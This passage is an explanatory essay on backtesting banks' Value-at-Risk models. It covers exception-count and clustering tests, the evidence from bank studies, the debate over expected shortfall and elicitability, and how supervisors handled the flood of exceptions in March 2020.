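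Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, points out that the formula requires the logarithm of zero when there are no exceptions. An accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years. Treating the term with that logarithm as zero gives a statistic of about 5.03, so the test would reject the model as too cautious. The Basel zones don't penalize a model for having too few exceptions, since a bank that overstates its risk already has to hold more capital.

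The more serious problem is power, the chance that a test detects a bad model. Campbell, citing Kupiec, says one year of data gives only a 65% chance of catching a bank that reports its 97% VaR as a 99% VaR. He gives this figure for a cut-off of eight exceptions, but it fits seven better. The Committee's probabilities for 250 days give a detection rate of 62.5% with a cut-off of seven and 47.6% with eight, and Campbell's year is only slightly longer, at 255 days. With either cut-off, a bank could understate its risk by about a fifth and have a good chance of passing.

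Campbell also simulated a year of trading results with changing volatility, in which an imaginary bank understated its VaR by a fixed percentage. He ran the simulation 1,000 times for each percentage. Kupiec's test detected a 5% understatement in 6.3% of runs, barely more often than it should reject an accurate model. It detected a 10% understatement in 19.4% of runs and a 20% understatement in 69%.

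Lopez notes that Kupiec's test is already the most powerful of its kind for a sample of a given length, so a cleverer formula that still used only the number of exceptions would not help much. The problem is too little data, since an accurate model produces two or three exceptions a year and a rather bad one produces seven or eight.

According to Campbell, using two years of data raises the chance of detecting the 97% model from 65% to roughly 90%. If the Committee's method were applied to 500 days, the yellow zone would begin at nine exceptions and the red zone at fifteen. An accurate model would leave the green zone 6.7% of the time instead of 10.8%, and a 97% model would stay in it 3.5% of the time instead of 12.8%. A 98% model would still stay in the green zone about a third of the time.

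A supervisor using two years of data would judge a bank partly on a model or portfolio it might have replaced eighteen months earlier, and would take longer to detect a recent fault. The Basel Committee wanted as many observations as possible but also regular checks, so it settled on twelve months of data.

### Limits for single trading desks

A bank-wide count can hide a desk with too many exceptions, because that desk's losses may coincide with another's gains. Under the current standard, each desk that uses the internal model must therefore pass its own backtest. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets two limits on exceptions over the latest twelve months, and a desk that exceeds either one must use the standardised approach for all its positions.

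| Desk VaR level | Average exceptions with an accurate model | Limit | Limit as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 12 | 4.8 |
| 97.5% | 6.25 | 30 | 4.8 |

Both limits are 4.8 times the number of exceptions an accurate model should produce, but they are not equally strict. If a desk's results follow a normal distribution and its model understates their size, the true risk has to be about 40% above the reported figure before the desk averages 12 exceptions at the 99% level, and about 67% above it before the desk averages 30 at the 97.5% level. Such a desk will nearly always break the 99% limit first. The 97.5% limit is more likely to matter for a desk that often loses somewhat more than its model predicts but rarely suffers an extreme loss.

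The desk limits are looser than the bank-wide zones. If its days were independent, an accurate desk would have more than 12 exceptions in about two years out of a million. But by the Committee's probabilities, a desk whose 99% VaR really has 97% coverage would have 12 or fewer in 96% of years. A desk with 95% coverage, which on average has five times as many exceptions as it should, would still have 12 or fewer in 51.8% of years.

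Three reasons support a looser limit for desks. A large bank may have dozens of desks, and if five exceptions were enough to fail, about one accurate desk in ten would lose its model every year by chance. Failing is also harsher than an add-on, because the desk loses the use of its model altogether. Finally, the desk's VaR must give equal weight to every day of the past twelve months, so it rises slowly when markets become volatile, and even a well-built model can then have several exceptions in a few weeks. These reasons explain a limit above five more easily than one as high as 12, since by the binomial calculation a limit of ten would already fail fewer than one accurate desk in 4,000 each year.

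Testing at two levels is an improvement in principle, because ordinary bad days carry information that the very worst days do not. In a simulation, Campbell compared Kupiec's test with one that sorts each day's result into four bands, with boundaries at the worst 1%, 5% and 10% of outcomes. The banded test detected a 10% understatement of VaR in 35.9% of runs, compared with 19.4% for Kupiec's test. The desk rules collect some of this extra information, but their limits are so high that only a very large error is likely to breach them.

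## What a simple count of exceptions leaves out

A count of exceptions does not show when they happened or how far each loss exceeded VaR. Four exceptions in four different months count the same as four on consecutive days. Losses that come together can use up a bank's capital before it has time to raise more or cut its positions, and they often mean that its model has not adjusted to changes in the market. Statisticians have workable tests for the timing of exceptions. Testing their size is harder, and for years experts disagreed about whether anyone could do it properly.

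### Why the zones need independent days

The binomial formula multiplies daily probabilities together, which is right only if the chance of an exception on Tuesday is still 1% after an exception on Monday.

Turbulent days tend to follow one another, but a good model raises VaR when markets turn rough, so the chance of an exception stays at 1%. O'Brien and Szerszen write this condition as E(*I*ₜ₊₁ | Ωₜ) = *q*, where *I* is 1 on a day with an exception and 0 on any other day, Ωₜ is everything the bank knows on the evening of day *t*, and *q* is 1%. If the condition holds every evening, exceptions are independent however the market behaves. Clusters of exceptions are therefore evidence against the model, even if the market was volatile for weeks.

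A model can have the right coverage on average and still break this condition. Suppose a bank's VaR never changes, and four years in five are calm. Exceptions come on 0.25% of days in calm years and on 4% of days in turbulent ones, which averages out at exactly 1%. In calm years the bank is almost always in the green zone, so the supervisor doesn't find out about the flaw until turbulence arrives. In turbulent years the bank lands in the red zone 54.5% of the time, according to the Committee's probabilities for 96% coverage. Over the long run, the bank is in the red zone about one year in nine, compared with one in 4,000 for a model that is accurate every day.

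### Christoffersen's test

Peter Christoffersen published the standard test for clustering in 1998. It compares the chance of an exception on the day after an exception with the chance on the day after an ordinary day. In the version that O'Brien and Szerszen give in their appendix, the tester sorts every pair of consecutive days into four groups:

- *n*₀₀: an ordinary day, then another ordinary day;
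- *n*₀₁: an ordinary day, then an exception;
- *n*₁₀: an exception, then an ordinary day;
- *n*₁₁: an exception, then another exception.

The share of ordinary days followed by an exception is *q*₀₁ = *n*₀₁/(*n*₀₀ + *n*₀₁), and the share of exceptions followed by another is *q*₁₁ = *n*₁₁/(*n*₁₀ + *n*₁₁). If exceptions are independent, both are estimates of a single rate *q*, the share of all the pairs that end in an exception. The statistic measures how much better two separate rates fit the record than one:

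LR = 2 ln [ (1 − *q*₀₁)^*n*₀₀ × *q*₀₁^*n*₀₁ × (1 − *q*₁₁)^*n*₁₀ × *q*₁₁^*n*₁₁ / ((1 − *q*)^(*n*₀₀ + *n*₁₀) × *q*^(*n*₀₁ + *n*₁₁)) ]

As with Kupiec's test, a value above 3.84 rejects the model at the 5% level.

Suppose a bank has exceptions on days 40, 41, 120 and 200 of a 250-day year. Four exceptions put it in the green zone, and Kupiec's statistic is 0.77. The year has 249 pairs of consecutive days, with *n*₀₀ = 242, *n*₀₁ = 3, *n*₁₀ = 3 and *n*₁₁ = 1. An exception followed 1.2% of ordinary days and 25% of exceptions. The independence statistic is 4.11, so the model fails the clustering test despite passing the test of the exception count.

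If four exceptions fell at random in 250 days, at least two would be adjacent in only about 4.7% of years, so rejecting a model over one adjacent pair is less harsh than it may seem.

| Pattern of four exceptions in 250 days | Kupiec's statistic (count) | Christoffersen's statistic (clustering) |
|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Two adjacent, two far apart | 0.77 | 4.11 |
| Four days in a row | 0.77 | 23.5 |
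| Every other day for a week | 0.77 | 0.13 |

The last row shows a weakness in the test. Four exceptions within seven trading days are a clear cluster, but none directly follows another, so the test treats them like exceptions spread over the year. In 2004 Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier proposed a test based on the number of days between exceptions. With an accurate 99% model, the gaps average 100 days, and a long wait does not make the next exception any more or less likely. Clustered exceptions produce too many very short and very long gaps. For the every-other-day pattern, with exceptions on days 101, 103, 105 and 107, the gap test gives a statistic of about 8.

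Both tests need exceptions, and an accurate model has fewer than two in 28.6% of years. Christoffersen also added his statistic to Kupiec's to check the count and the timing together. The bank in the example passes this joint test with 4.88, because the sum has a higher threshold, 5.99, and the bank's good count partly hides its bad timing.

### The record of six banks around the Russian default

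*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses the daily VaR forecasts and trading results of six large US banks. The data run from January 1998 to March 2000, starting earlier for one bank, and cover 3,640 trading days across the six banks. Accurate models would have produced about 36 exceptions. The banks had 16, and one bank had none. At four banks, the average VaR was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss exceeded on only 1% of days.

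Fourteen of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. The banks had exceptions on 3.6% of days in those three months and on about 0.06% of days in the rest of the period. The losses were also large. At one bank, losses on exception days exceeded VaR by an average of more than three times the bank's average VaR.

One bank had six exceptions in 581 days, almost exactly the 5.8 expected from an accurate model, but it failed the independence test with a statistic of 4.00. A single pair of exceptions on consecutive days is enough to produce that figure. Another bank had all three of its exceptions in the same three months, but its statistic was only 0.03 because no two were adjacent. With so few exceptions, the result depends on whether two happened to fall on consecutive days. The fact that nearly all the exceptions fell in one quarter is better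 evidence of clustering than the test results.

Berkowitz and O'Brien give several reasons why VaR figures were high in ordinary times. The trading results included fees, which the models left out. Some banks calculated VaR separately for different parts of the book and added the figures, which ignores the chance that a gain in one part will offset a loss in another. Regulators required this simple sum across major risk categories. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, gave another reason, that banks faced no penalty for having too few exceptions.

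### Five banks before and during the financial crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen repeated the exercise for their five banks, with data from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. They split the data at June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to fail. They also built a benchmark for each bank with GARCH, a standard statistical model of changing volatility, using only the bank's own past trading results.

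A GARCH model updates its estimate of the variance of the bank's results every day:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = *b*₀ + *b*₁σ²ₜ + *b*₂ε²ₜ

Tomorrow's variance is a constant, plus *b*₁ times today's variance estimate, plus *b*₂ times the square of today's surprise, which is the gap between the day's actual and expected results. The 99% VaR is 2.33 times the standard deviation, adjusted for the expected result. For the bank with a VaR of $50 million, if *b*₁ is 0.85, *b*₂ is 0.10, and the constant keeps VaR at $50 million in normal conditions, a loss of $60 million raises VaR overnight to about $65 million. A second loss of the same size the next day raises it to about $75 million.

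| Bank | Bank's own VaR, before June 2007 | Bank's own VaR, from June 2007 | GARCH VaR, from June 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0 | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The figures are the share of days with an exception. At 10%, the second bank would have about 25 exceptions in a year. Yet over the whole period, before and during the crisis, the share differed significantly from 1% at only one bank, because years with almost no exceptions offset the many in the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen found strong evidence of clustering at every bank, and almost every exception fell in the crisis.

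Within the crisis period, the second bank passed the independence test even though it had the most exceptions. Its exceptions were so frequent throughout the period that one hardly raised the chance of another. That bank is easy to identify from the count, so a supervisor needs both the count and the independence test.

The GARCH benchmark used no information about the banks' positions, yet it had fewer exceptions than the bank's own model at four of the five banks. Its exceptions clearly clustered only at the fourth bank. But its exception rate was still two to three times the 1% standard, and its VaR overreacted to very large losses and then stayed too high. At three of the banks, it also predicted the size of the next day's profit or loss less accurately than the bank's own VaR did. Because the benchmark is fitted to total profit, it cannot show managers which positions are dangerous,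 so it is more useful as a check on a bank's model than as a replacement.

Berkowitz and O'Brien found a similar pattern in the autumn of 1998. The GARCH VaRs at four of the five banks with exceptions rose by 80% to 250% from their level of the previous three months, while the banks' own VaRs changed by −20% to +30%. The comparison slightly favours GARCH because, for the first 165 days, they fitted it to the same results it was forecasting, but they report similar findings for the later days alone.

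Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, studied seven large international banks around 2007–9. They found VaR too high before and after the crisis. During it, some banks overstated their risk and others had clusters of exceptions. Simple GARCH models again did better, and Tran and Tran blame the banks for choosing unsuitable models. Poor model choice is part of the explanation, but banks also had a financial reason to report a low VaR. It is hard to tell from these studies whether a bank's model was just slow to adjust or was chosen because it gave a low VaR.

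### Why historical simulation reacts slowly

Three of the banks O'Brien and Szerszen studied used standard historical simulation, in which one new loss can move VaR only one place in the ranking of past days. With a 500-day window, a $60 million loss moves VaR from the fifth-worst result to what used to be the fourth-worst. For the bank with a $50 million VaR, that adds perhaps $2 million, compared with $15 million under the GARCH model.

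Suppose volatility suddenly doubles and stays there, raising the correct VaR to $100 million. If results follow a normal distribution and the positions stay the same, historical simulation gives about $54 million after a month, $64 million after three months and $88 million after a year. It reaches $100 million only after two years, when the last calm day leaves the window. The bank should expect about six exceptions in the first three months, enough to put it in the yellow zone. Turbulent days also keep VaR high long after markets have settled.

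Banks often made the delay longer by updating their price histories infrequently. O'Brien and Szerszen report that updates ranged from daily to quarterly, with an average lag of about a month. In the crisis, fluctuations lasting less than a quarter accounted for 80% to 98% of the variation in the size of the banks' daily results, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in their VaR. Regulators also contributed by requiring at least one year of price history, which Berkowitz and O'Brien point out rules out a fast reaction.

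A large bank cannot simply fit a GARCH model to every price it is exposed to, because it would also have to model how thousands of prices move together. Both studies suggest a compromise in which the bank first uses historical simulation to work out what its current positions would have made on each past day, then fits a single volatility model to that series. This keeps the information about current positions and reacts faster. O'Brien and Szerszen warn that sudden jumps would remain a problem, and a model with jumps that they tried did worse in the crisis.

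The supervisors' backtest cannot detect a model that adapts slowly in calm years, when such a model has few exceptions or none. Manganelli's claim that the test has "zero power" against these models is too strong, because a bank with exceptions on 5% or 10% of days will soon leave the green zone. In 2020 sudden turbulence again produced enough exceptions for supervisors to grant relief. Manganelli suggests using two or three years of data and testing the timing of exceptions as well as their number. More data alone could make the test worse, because a longer window is more likely to mix calm and turbulent periods, whose low and high exception counts cancel out.

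### Why capital moved to expected shortfall

A bank can also have the right number of exceptions at well-spaced times and still face ruinous losses. Suppose a trading desk sells insurance against a market crash. It makes $1 million on 99.9% of days and loses $500 million on the other 0.1%, about once every four years. Because it loses money on fewer than 1% of days, its 99% VaR is zero, and in most years it has no exceptions.

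The desk's 97.5% expected shortfall is higher. The worst 2.5% of days consists of the 0.1% with a $500 million loss and 2.4% with a $1 million gain, so the average loss is (0.1 × 500 − 2.4 × 1)/2.5, or about $19 million. That is far less than the desk could lose, but it grows if the possible loss grows.

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) gave VaR's failure to capture extreme losses as the main reason for dropping it from the capital calculation. The Committee also found that the 1996 approach had given banks an incentive to take on such risks. It set expected shortfall at the 97.5% level because that captures broadly the same amount of risk as a 99% VaR, and it expected the results to be more stable and often less sensitive to single extreme observations. For ordinary portfolios, the switch by itself makes little difference. Even with the fat tails of Student's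 *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, 97.5% expected shortfall is only about 5% higher than 99% VaR. The switch matters most for books like the crash insurer's.

The daily backtest still counts exceptions against VaR. Expected shortfall is hard to check because it depends on the size of rare losses, and a year contains only about six days in the worst 2.5%. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it for their banks in four ways. For the second bank, the averages ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations of its results before the crisis and from 3.0 to 10.0 during it, so the crisis estimate depended mostly on the method. With the most elaborate method, the average loss on days when results fell below the model's VaR was 20% to 83% larger than the expected shortfall the model gave for those days.

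### The dispute over whether anyone can backtest it

Doubts about testing expected shortfall came before the Committee's choice. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that expected shortfall is not "elicitable", meaning that no scoring rule gives the best average score, over many days, to the forecaster who reports the true value.

VaR has such a rule. Let *v* be the reported VaR and *x* the day's result, both negative for losses. The score, which the forecaster wants to keep low, is

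*S*(*v*, *x*) = (1{*x* ≤ *v*} − 0.01) × (*v* − *x*)

where 1{*x* ≤ *v*} is 1 on a day with an exception and 0 otherwise. On an ordinary day the bank pays 1% of the distance between its result and its VaR. On a day with an exception it pays 99% of the excess. If VaR is $50 million, a gain of $10 million costs 0.6 and a loss of $80 million costs 29.7. Too high a VaR costs a little every day and too low a VaR costs a lot on a few days, and the average is lowest at the true 99% VaR.

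A score can expose bad forecasts that a count of exceptions cannot. Suppose a bank reports a VaR of $1 billion on 245 days of the year and zero on five scattered days, with an even chance of losing money on each of those five. It will average 2.5 exceptions a year, seldom on adjacent days, so it will usually pass both Kupiec's test and Christoffersen's even though its reports contain no information about its risk. But its penalty will be about 10 points on every day that it reports $1 billion, compared with about 0.5 for an honest bank.

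Expected shortfall has no rule of this kind. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains that an elicitable measure must have "convex level sets", meaning that if it assigns two portfolios the same value, it must assign that value to any random mixture of them as well. Expected shortfall does not meet this condition. Suppose portfolio A loses $10 million every day, while portfolio B loses $20 million on 1.25% of days and nothing on the rest. Both have an expected shortfall of $10 million at the 97.5% level. If a coin toss each morning decides which one the bank holds, the worst 2.5% of days consists of 0.625% with a $20 million loss and 1.875% with a $10 million loss, so the expected shortfall is $12.5 million.

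If a scoring rule always gave the true figure the best expected score, $10 million would be the best report for both A and B. A report's expected score for the mixture is the average of its expected scores for A and B, so $10 million would also be the best report for the mixture, although the true figure is $12.5 million. No scoring rule can therefore reward the true figure in all three cases. VaR doesn't have this problem, because if losses exceed a given amount on 1% of days in both portfolios, they also exceed it on 1% of days in the mixture.

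Expected shortfall can be backtested even though it isn't elicitable. Some people had concluded otherwise, but Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely argued in 2014 that elicitability matters for comparing models, not for checking whether a single model is right. A supervisor can divide each loss beyond VaR by that day's expected shortfall and see whether the ratios average about one. Variance isn't elicitable either, and statisticians routinely test variance forecasts.

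Gneiting himself accepted that elicitability is irrelevant to the traditional kind of backtest in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015). But to judge whether an average ratio of 1.3 is bad luck, the tester has to know how widely large losses vary, which depends on the shape of the distribution beyond VaR. Counting exceptions requires no assumption about that shape. Expected shortfall is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to 2.5%, so the method in *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) avoids the problem by testing several VaR levels at once, as an indirect test of expected shortfall.

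Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel then largely removed Gneiting's obstacle. They proved that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair, with scoring rules of the form

*S*(*v*, *e*, *x*) = (1{*x* ≤ *v*} − α)(*G*₁(*v*) − *G*₁(*x*)) + *G*₂(*e*) [ 1{*x* ≤ *v*}(*v* − *x*)/α + *e* − *v* ] − *H*(*e*)

Here *e* is the reported expected shortfall, α is 2.5%, *G*₁ and *G*₂ are increasing functions, and *H* is the function whose derivative is *G*₂. The first part scores VaR alone. Once VaR is right, the best *e* in the rest makes the square bracket average zero, so it equals VaR plus the average excess on the days beyond it. The coin-toss example no longer causes trouble, because portfolios A and B have the same expected shortfall but different VaRs at the 97.5% level ($10 million and zero).

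A supervisor could use such a score to compare a bank's model with a standard method. Fissler and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 250 days in which each day's result was a signal known beforehand plus random noise. One model used the signal and the other ignored it, though it had the right coverage overall. When the bank had the better model, the traditional VaR count put it in the green zone 89% of the time, and the comparative test showed that it was better than the standard method 87% of the time. When the bank had the worse model, the traditional tests still tended to accept it because its exceptions were independent and came at the right rate, but the comparative test could show that the standard method was better.

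They suggest that a supervisor could go further and make the bank prove that its model beats the standard one, much as a drug company must show that a medicine works. At present, the supervisor has to show that the model is wrong.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that the joint score compares only pairs of VaR and expected shortfall forecasts, so a bank with a better VaR and a worse expected shortfall could still get the better score. Many scoring rules are also valid, and two of them can rank the same imperfect models differently, so a supervisor would have to choose one and defend it. Gneiting's theorem still holds for expected shortfall on its own, but because banks calculate VaR anyway, the theorem is no longer a strong reason to avoid testing expected shortfall, and the scarcity of large losses is a better one.

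Even a perfect test of daily expected shortfall would not test the capital figure, because banks calibrate that figure to a past crisis. Some risk factors lack price histories that go back far enough, so the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has each bank calculate the crisis figure with a reduced set of factors. The bank then scales it up by the ratio of two estimates from the last twelve months, one using all the factors and one using the reduced set. If the crisis figure is $300 million and the recent estimates are $120 million with all the factors and $100 million with the reduced set, the result is $360 million. A supervisor could in principle compare the $120 million with later losses, because it is a forecast for present conditions, although a year has few separate ten-day periods to test it on. The $300 million is an estimate for crisis conditions, so losses in an ordinary year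 cannot test it.

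## Where the rule is automatic and where supervisors decide

The Basel Committee meant the scale of add-ons to apply with almost no judgement when a bank has ten or more exceptions. The bank counts its exceptions, finds the number in the table and multiplies. For five to nine exceptions, the Committee gave supervisors a presumption to start from and let banks argue against it.

### Who has to prove what in the yellow zone

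In its 1996 framework, the Basel Committee wrote that increases in the yellow zone were "not meant to be purely automatic" and that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". But it also wanted banks to still have a reason to improve their models, so supervisors should presume that the increase applies unless the bank proves that its model is "fundamentally sound".

The burden of proof matters a great deal because a year of data is weak evidence. Five exceptions are too few to reject a model at the usual 5% level, so a supervisor who had to prove a fault from the count alone would usually fail. The bank has better evidence because it knows its positions and can inspect the model.

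The Committee suggested that a bank could bring its supervisor tests at other percentiles and separate backtests of parts of its trading book, which may trace a problem to one group of traders or one component of the model. The bank should also have a written explanation for every exception. The supervisor can then consider things that the number of exceptions leaves out, such as how far each loss exceeded VaR and how well the bank manages its risks generally.

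### Four kinds of explanation

The Committee sorted the possible causes of an exception into four groups and suggested a response to each.

| Cause | The Committee's examples | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity of the model | An overseas office reports its positions wrongly, or the computer divides by 250 when it should divide by 225 | Apply the add-on and expect a substantial review; in severe cases, consider withdrawing the model |
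| Precision of the model | Too few maturity bands for bonds, or a missing yield spread | Tolerate some of this, but apply the add-on if the bank is more prone to it than others |
| Bad luck or unexpected markets | The one day in a hundred, or a jump in volatility or correlations | Do not assume that the model needs redesigning; the add-on may be unwarranted |
| Intraday trading | A large, losing change in positions after the evening's forecast | Consider the add-on, even though the VaR model may be sound |

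The hardest cases fall between the second group and the third. Suppose volatility doubles and a bank using historical simulation has six exceptions in three months. The bank can argue that markets moved more than anyone expected, and the supervisor can reply that a model that relied on more recent prices would have adjusted within days. The Committee correctly observed that no VaR model is immune to such shifts, because all of them rely on past prices. But some adjust much faster than others, and the Committee did not say how slow a model must be before its slowness counts as a fault.

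A year whose exceptions have different causes is also awkward to judge, and the Committee gave no method for counting it. Suppose the bank with a VaR of $50 million has seven exceptions, four from one turbulent week and three because an overseas office misreported its positions. Counting all seven raises its capital requirement from about $474 million to about $577 million. If the supervisor excuses the four from the turbulent week, the other three leave the bank in the green zone with no add-on, even though misreported positions are an integrity problem, for which the Committee wanted the add-on to apply.

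### The red zone and its one escape

At ten exceptions, the Committee wanted supervisors to stop weighing explanations and automatically raise the multiplier from 3 to 4. It also wanted an investigation into the cause and immediate work by the bank on its model. Its reason was that an accurate model would rarely "independently generate" ten exceptions in a year.

Supervisors have some discretion when a bank's exceptions are not independent. In what the Committee called a major regime shift, volatilities and correlations change across many markets at once. Unless a bank updates its estimates instantly, it may have many exceptions within a few weeks, all for the same reason. Ten exceptions from one event are weaker evidence against a model than ten from separate events, so the supervisor might only require the bank to update its model as quickly as its procedures safely allow.

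The Committee wanted supervisors to make allowances for ten or more exceptions "only under the most extraordinary circumstances". A bank with nine exceptions from a volatile month could ask its supervisor for leniency, but a bank with ten needed a much rarer event to justify it.

### The firmer wording of the current standard

The Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, which took effect on 15 December 2019, still repeats these passages on the burden of proof, the four kinds of explanation and the exception for regime shifts almost word for word. It was the Committee's current text when markets fell three months later.

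The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's standard for the new trading-book rules is firmer. In the amber zone, the supervisor "will impose" an add-on, and the number of exceptions should "generally inform" its size. In the red zone, the supervisor will automatically raise the multiplier or may withdraw the model. Banks must still document and explain every exception, but the standard no longer describes what effect a good explanation can have.

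The current guidance omits the burden of proof, the four groups and the regime-shift passage. But the Basel Committee still calls the responses in its table "presumptive" and still advises supervisors to encourage a bank in the amber zone to present more information before they act. The two texts are hard to reconcile completely. The most natural reading is that a bank can still argue about the size of the add-on, but has much less room to argue that there should be none.

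The allowance for extraordinary events has moved to paragraph 32.45 of the new standard. Under that paragraph, according to *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* by Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) of the Federal Reserve, supervisors have flexibility over the multiplier and can let trading desks keep their models after failing a backtest.

### March 2020 at the banks

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, share prices collapsed, interest rates fell sharply and the extra yield on corporate bonds jumped. Banks had more exceptions in a few weeks than an accurate model should produce in two years.

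Few public counts of exceptions name the bank. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had six exceptions in the first quarter, according to *Six VAR breaches at ABN Amro in Q1*, and its multiplier rose from 3 to 3.5. Its market-risk capital charge rose by 57% in three months, to €1.7 billion. Even if the higher multiplier applied to the whole charge, it would have raised it by only about 17%, so most of the increase came from elsewhere, probably from a rise in VaR itself. The two large Swiss banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, also had exceptions around the same time, according to finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike*.

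The fullest evidence covers unnamed US banks. Abboud and colleagues collected data from 25 banks, including nine that the Federal Reserve considers systemically important. Those nine had 57 exceptions in the first quarter, an average of 6.3 per bank. Their losses on those days totalled about $6.3 billion, or $110 million per exception. Credit trading contributed to 50 of the 57 exceptions and interest-rate trading to 32, and several businesses often lost money on the same day.

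Abboud and colleagues tested whether better models would have performed adequately by running several simple ones on a hypothetical portfolio split equally among US shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds.

| VaR model | Exceptions, January to March 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, data and parameters updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, data updated daily, parameters from 2019 | 9 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
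| Historical simulation, data a week old | 9 |
| GARCH, data a week old, parameters from 2019 | 11 |

The banks' average was close to that of the best model, and Abboud and colleagues conclude that the markets, not faulty models, caused most of the exceptions. The comparison shows that a bank could not easily have obtained a better forecast, but not that the forecasts were accurate. The quarter had about 62 trading days, and an accurate 99% model with independent days would have six or more exceptions in only about one such quarter in 26,000.

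Abboud and colleagues also found that daily market moves in 2020 were mostly larger than in the 2008 crisis. On 12 March the VIX, an index of expected US stock-market volatility, rose by 24.9 points, 3.6 times their benchmark for 2007–9. This comparison slightly favours their argument, because it sets the worst day of 2020 against the threshold for the worst 1% of days in 2007–9, which is only about the eighth-worst day of those three years.

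### How supervisors granted relief

The US market-risk rule, which the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* cites as 12 CFR 3.204 and 217.204, ties the multiplier to the number of exceptions. But Abboud and colleagues note that a bank's main federal regulator may direct the bank to use a different one.

In March and April 2020 the regulators used this freedom to let certain banks keep the multiplier they had on 31 December 2019. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve explained the step on 1 May in an answer to a public question, and the OCC's *Market Risk* (2020) summarises that answer. They said they might need more time to find the root cause of the exceptions, according to RegReport's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020). The freeze ran until 30 September and reduced banks' required market-risk capital by about $3.3 billion,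 or 9%.

The freeze alone would only have postponed the increase, because exceptions from March 2020 stay in a 250-day count until March 2021. After studying the banks' data, the regulators then excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March (16 trading days). They kept the exceptions outside those dates after tracing most of them to month-end valuation adjustments or issuer-specific risks.

European supervisors had less freedom. EU law, which still applied in the UK until the end of 2020, set the add-on in Article 366 of the Capital Requirements Regulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/873* (2020) acknowledges that EU law did not fully give supervisors the discretion they had under the Basel framework to smooth out extraordinary events. Supervisors therefore started by lowering other parts of the requirement that they controlled.

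In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, acted on 30 March. UK banks hold separate capital for risks that their VaR models leave out. Under the PRA's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), a bank could reduce that capital by as much as new exceptions had raised the rest. The PRA gave an example with an unchanged VaR:

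| Exceptions | Multiplier | VaR-based capital | Capital for risks outside VaR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (before the crisis) | 3.00 | 1,000.0 | 400.0 | 1,400 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1,216.7 | 183.3 | 1,400 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1,283.3 | 116.7 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 1,333.3 | 66.7 | 1,400 |

The total stays the same until the separate capital reaches zero. If this bank had held only 200 for risks outside VaR, ten exceptions would have raised its total from 1,200 to about 1,333. The method therefore gave the most help to banks whose VaR models left out the most risk, which is odd for a scheme meant to excuse banks with sound models. It was probably used because it was quick and needed no change in the law.

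The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest euro-area banks, took a similar route. On 16 April the ECB (2020) announced a temporary cut in the component of market-risk capital that supervisors set themselves. Ganado's *ECB banking supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk* explains that the ECB lowered this "qualitative" multiplier to counteract the rise in the "quantitative" one, which depends on exceptions.

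In June 2020 the EU adopted Article 500c, which allowed supervisors to let a bank exclude exceptions that occurred between 1 January 2020 and 31 December 2021 (reproduced in Better Regulation's *Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend*, 2020). Supervisors could do this only in exceptional circumstances, case by case, and only if the exceptions did not result from faults in the model. The PRA ended the UK offset on 30 September and told banks to apply under the new article instead (*Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions*, 2020).

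Australia's regulator let banks disregard exceptions from March and April 2020, according to PwC's *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 on global market risk management*. The Basel Committee does not supervise banks, so it could not waive exceptions itself, but its guidance already allowed supervisors to treat exceptions caused by a regime shift more leniently.

### Was the relief justified?

The best argument for relief is that one shock caused most of the exceptions. The add-ons are set as if each exception were a separate piece of evidence, but the exceptions in March 2020 were closer to one piece of evidence repeated many times. Regulators also feared that banks would stop making markets and lending if capital requirements rose while they were losing money. Requirements were already rising because VaR was rising, and a higher multiplier would have raised them again for the same turbulence.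 By the summer the banks' models had absorbed the March data, but the exceptions would have kept the multiplier high until the following spring.

The banks' overall trading results were also better than the exceptions suggest, because the US count excludes profits on trades made during the day. At the largest US banks, these profits more than covered the losses on positions held overnight. Regulators can't rely on such profits in every crisis, though. In 2008 trading volumes dried up, and banks suffered large trading losses.

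However, the add-on is meant to correct a capital shortfall as well as punish poor modelling. The Basel Committee sized it to bring a bank's capital back to the 99% standard, and a VaR that is too low leaves the bank short of capital even if no one is to blame.

In *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, Anderson and Mawhirter (2023) use data on individual US trading desks and find that exceptions over the previous ten business days and the level of the VIX helped to predict new exceptions. Recent exceptions became a better predictor during the crisis. If a model is accurate, neither recent exceptions nor the VIX should help to predict new ones. These exceptions were therefore partly foreseeable, which doesn't fit well with bad luck.

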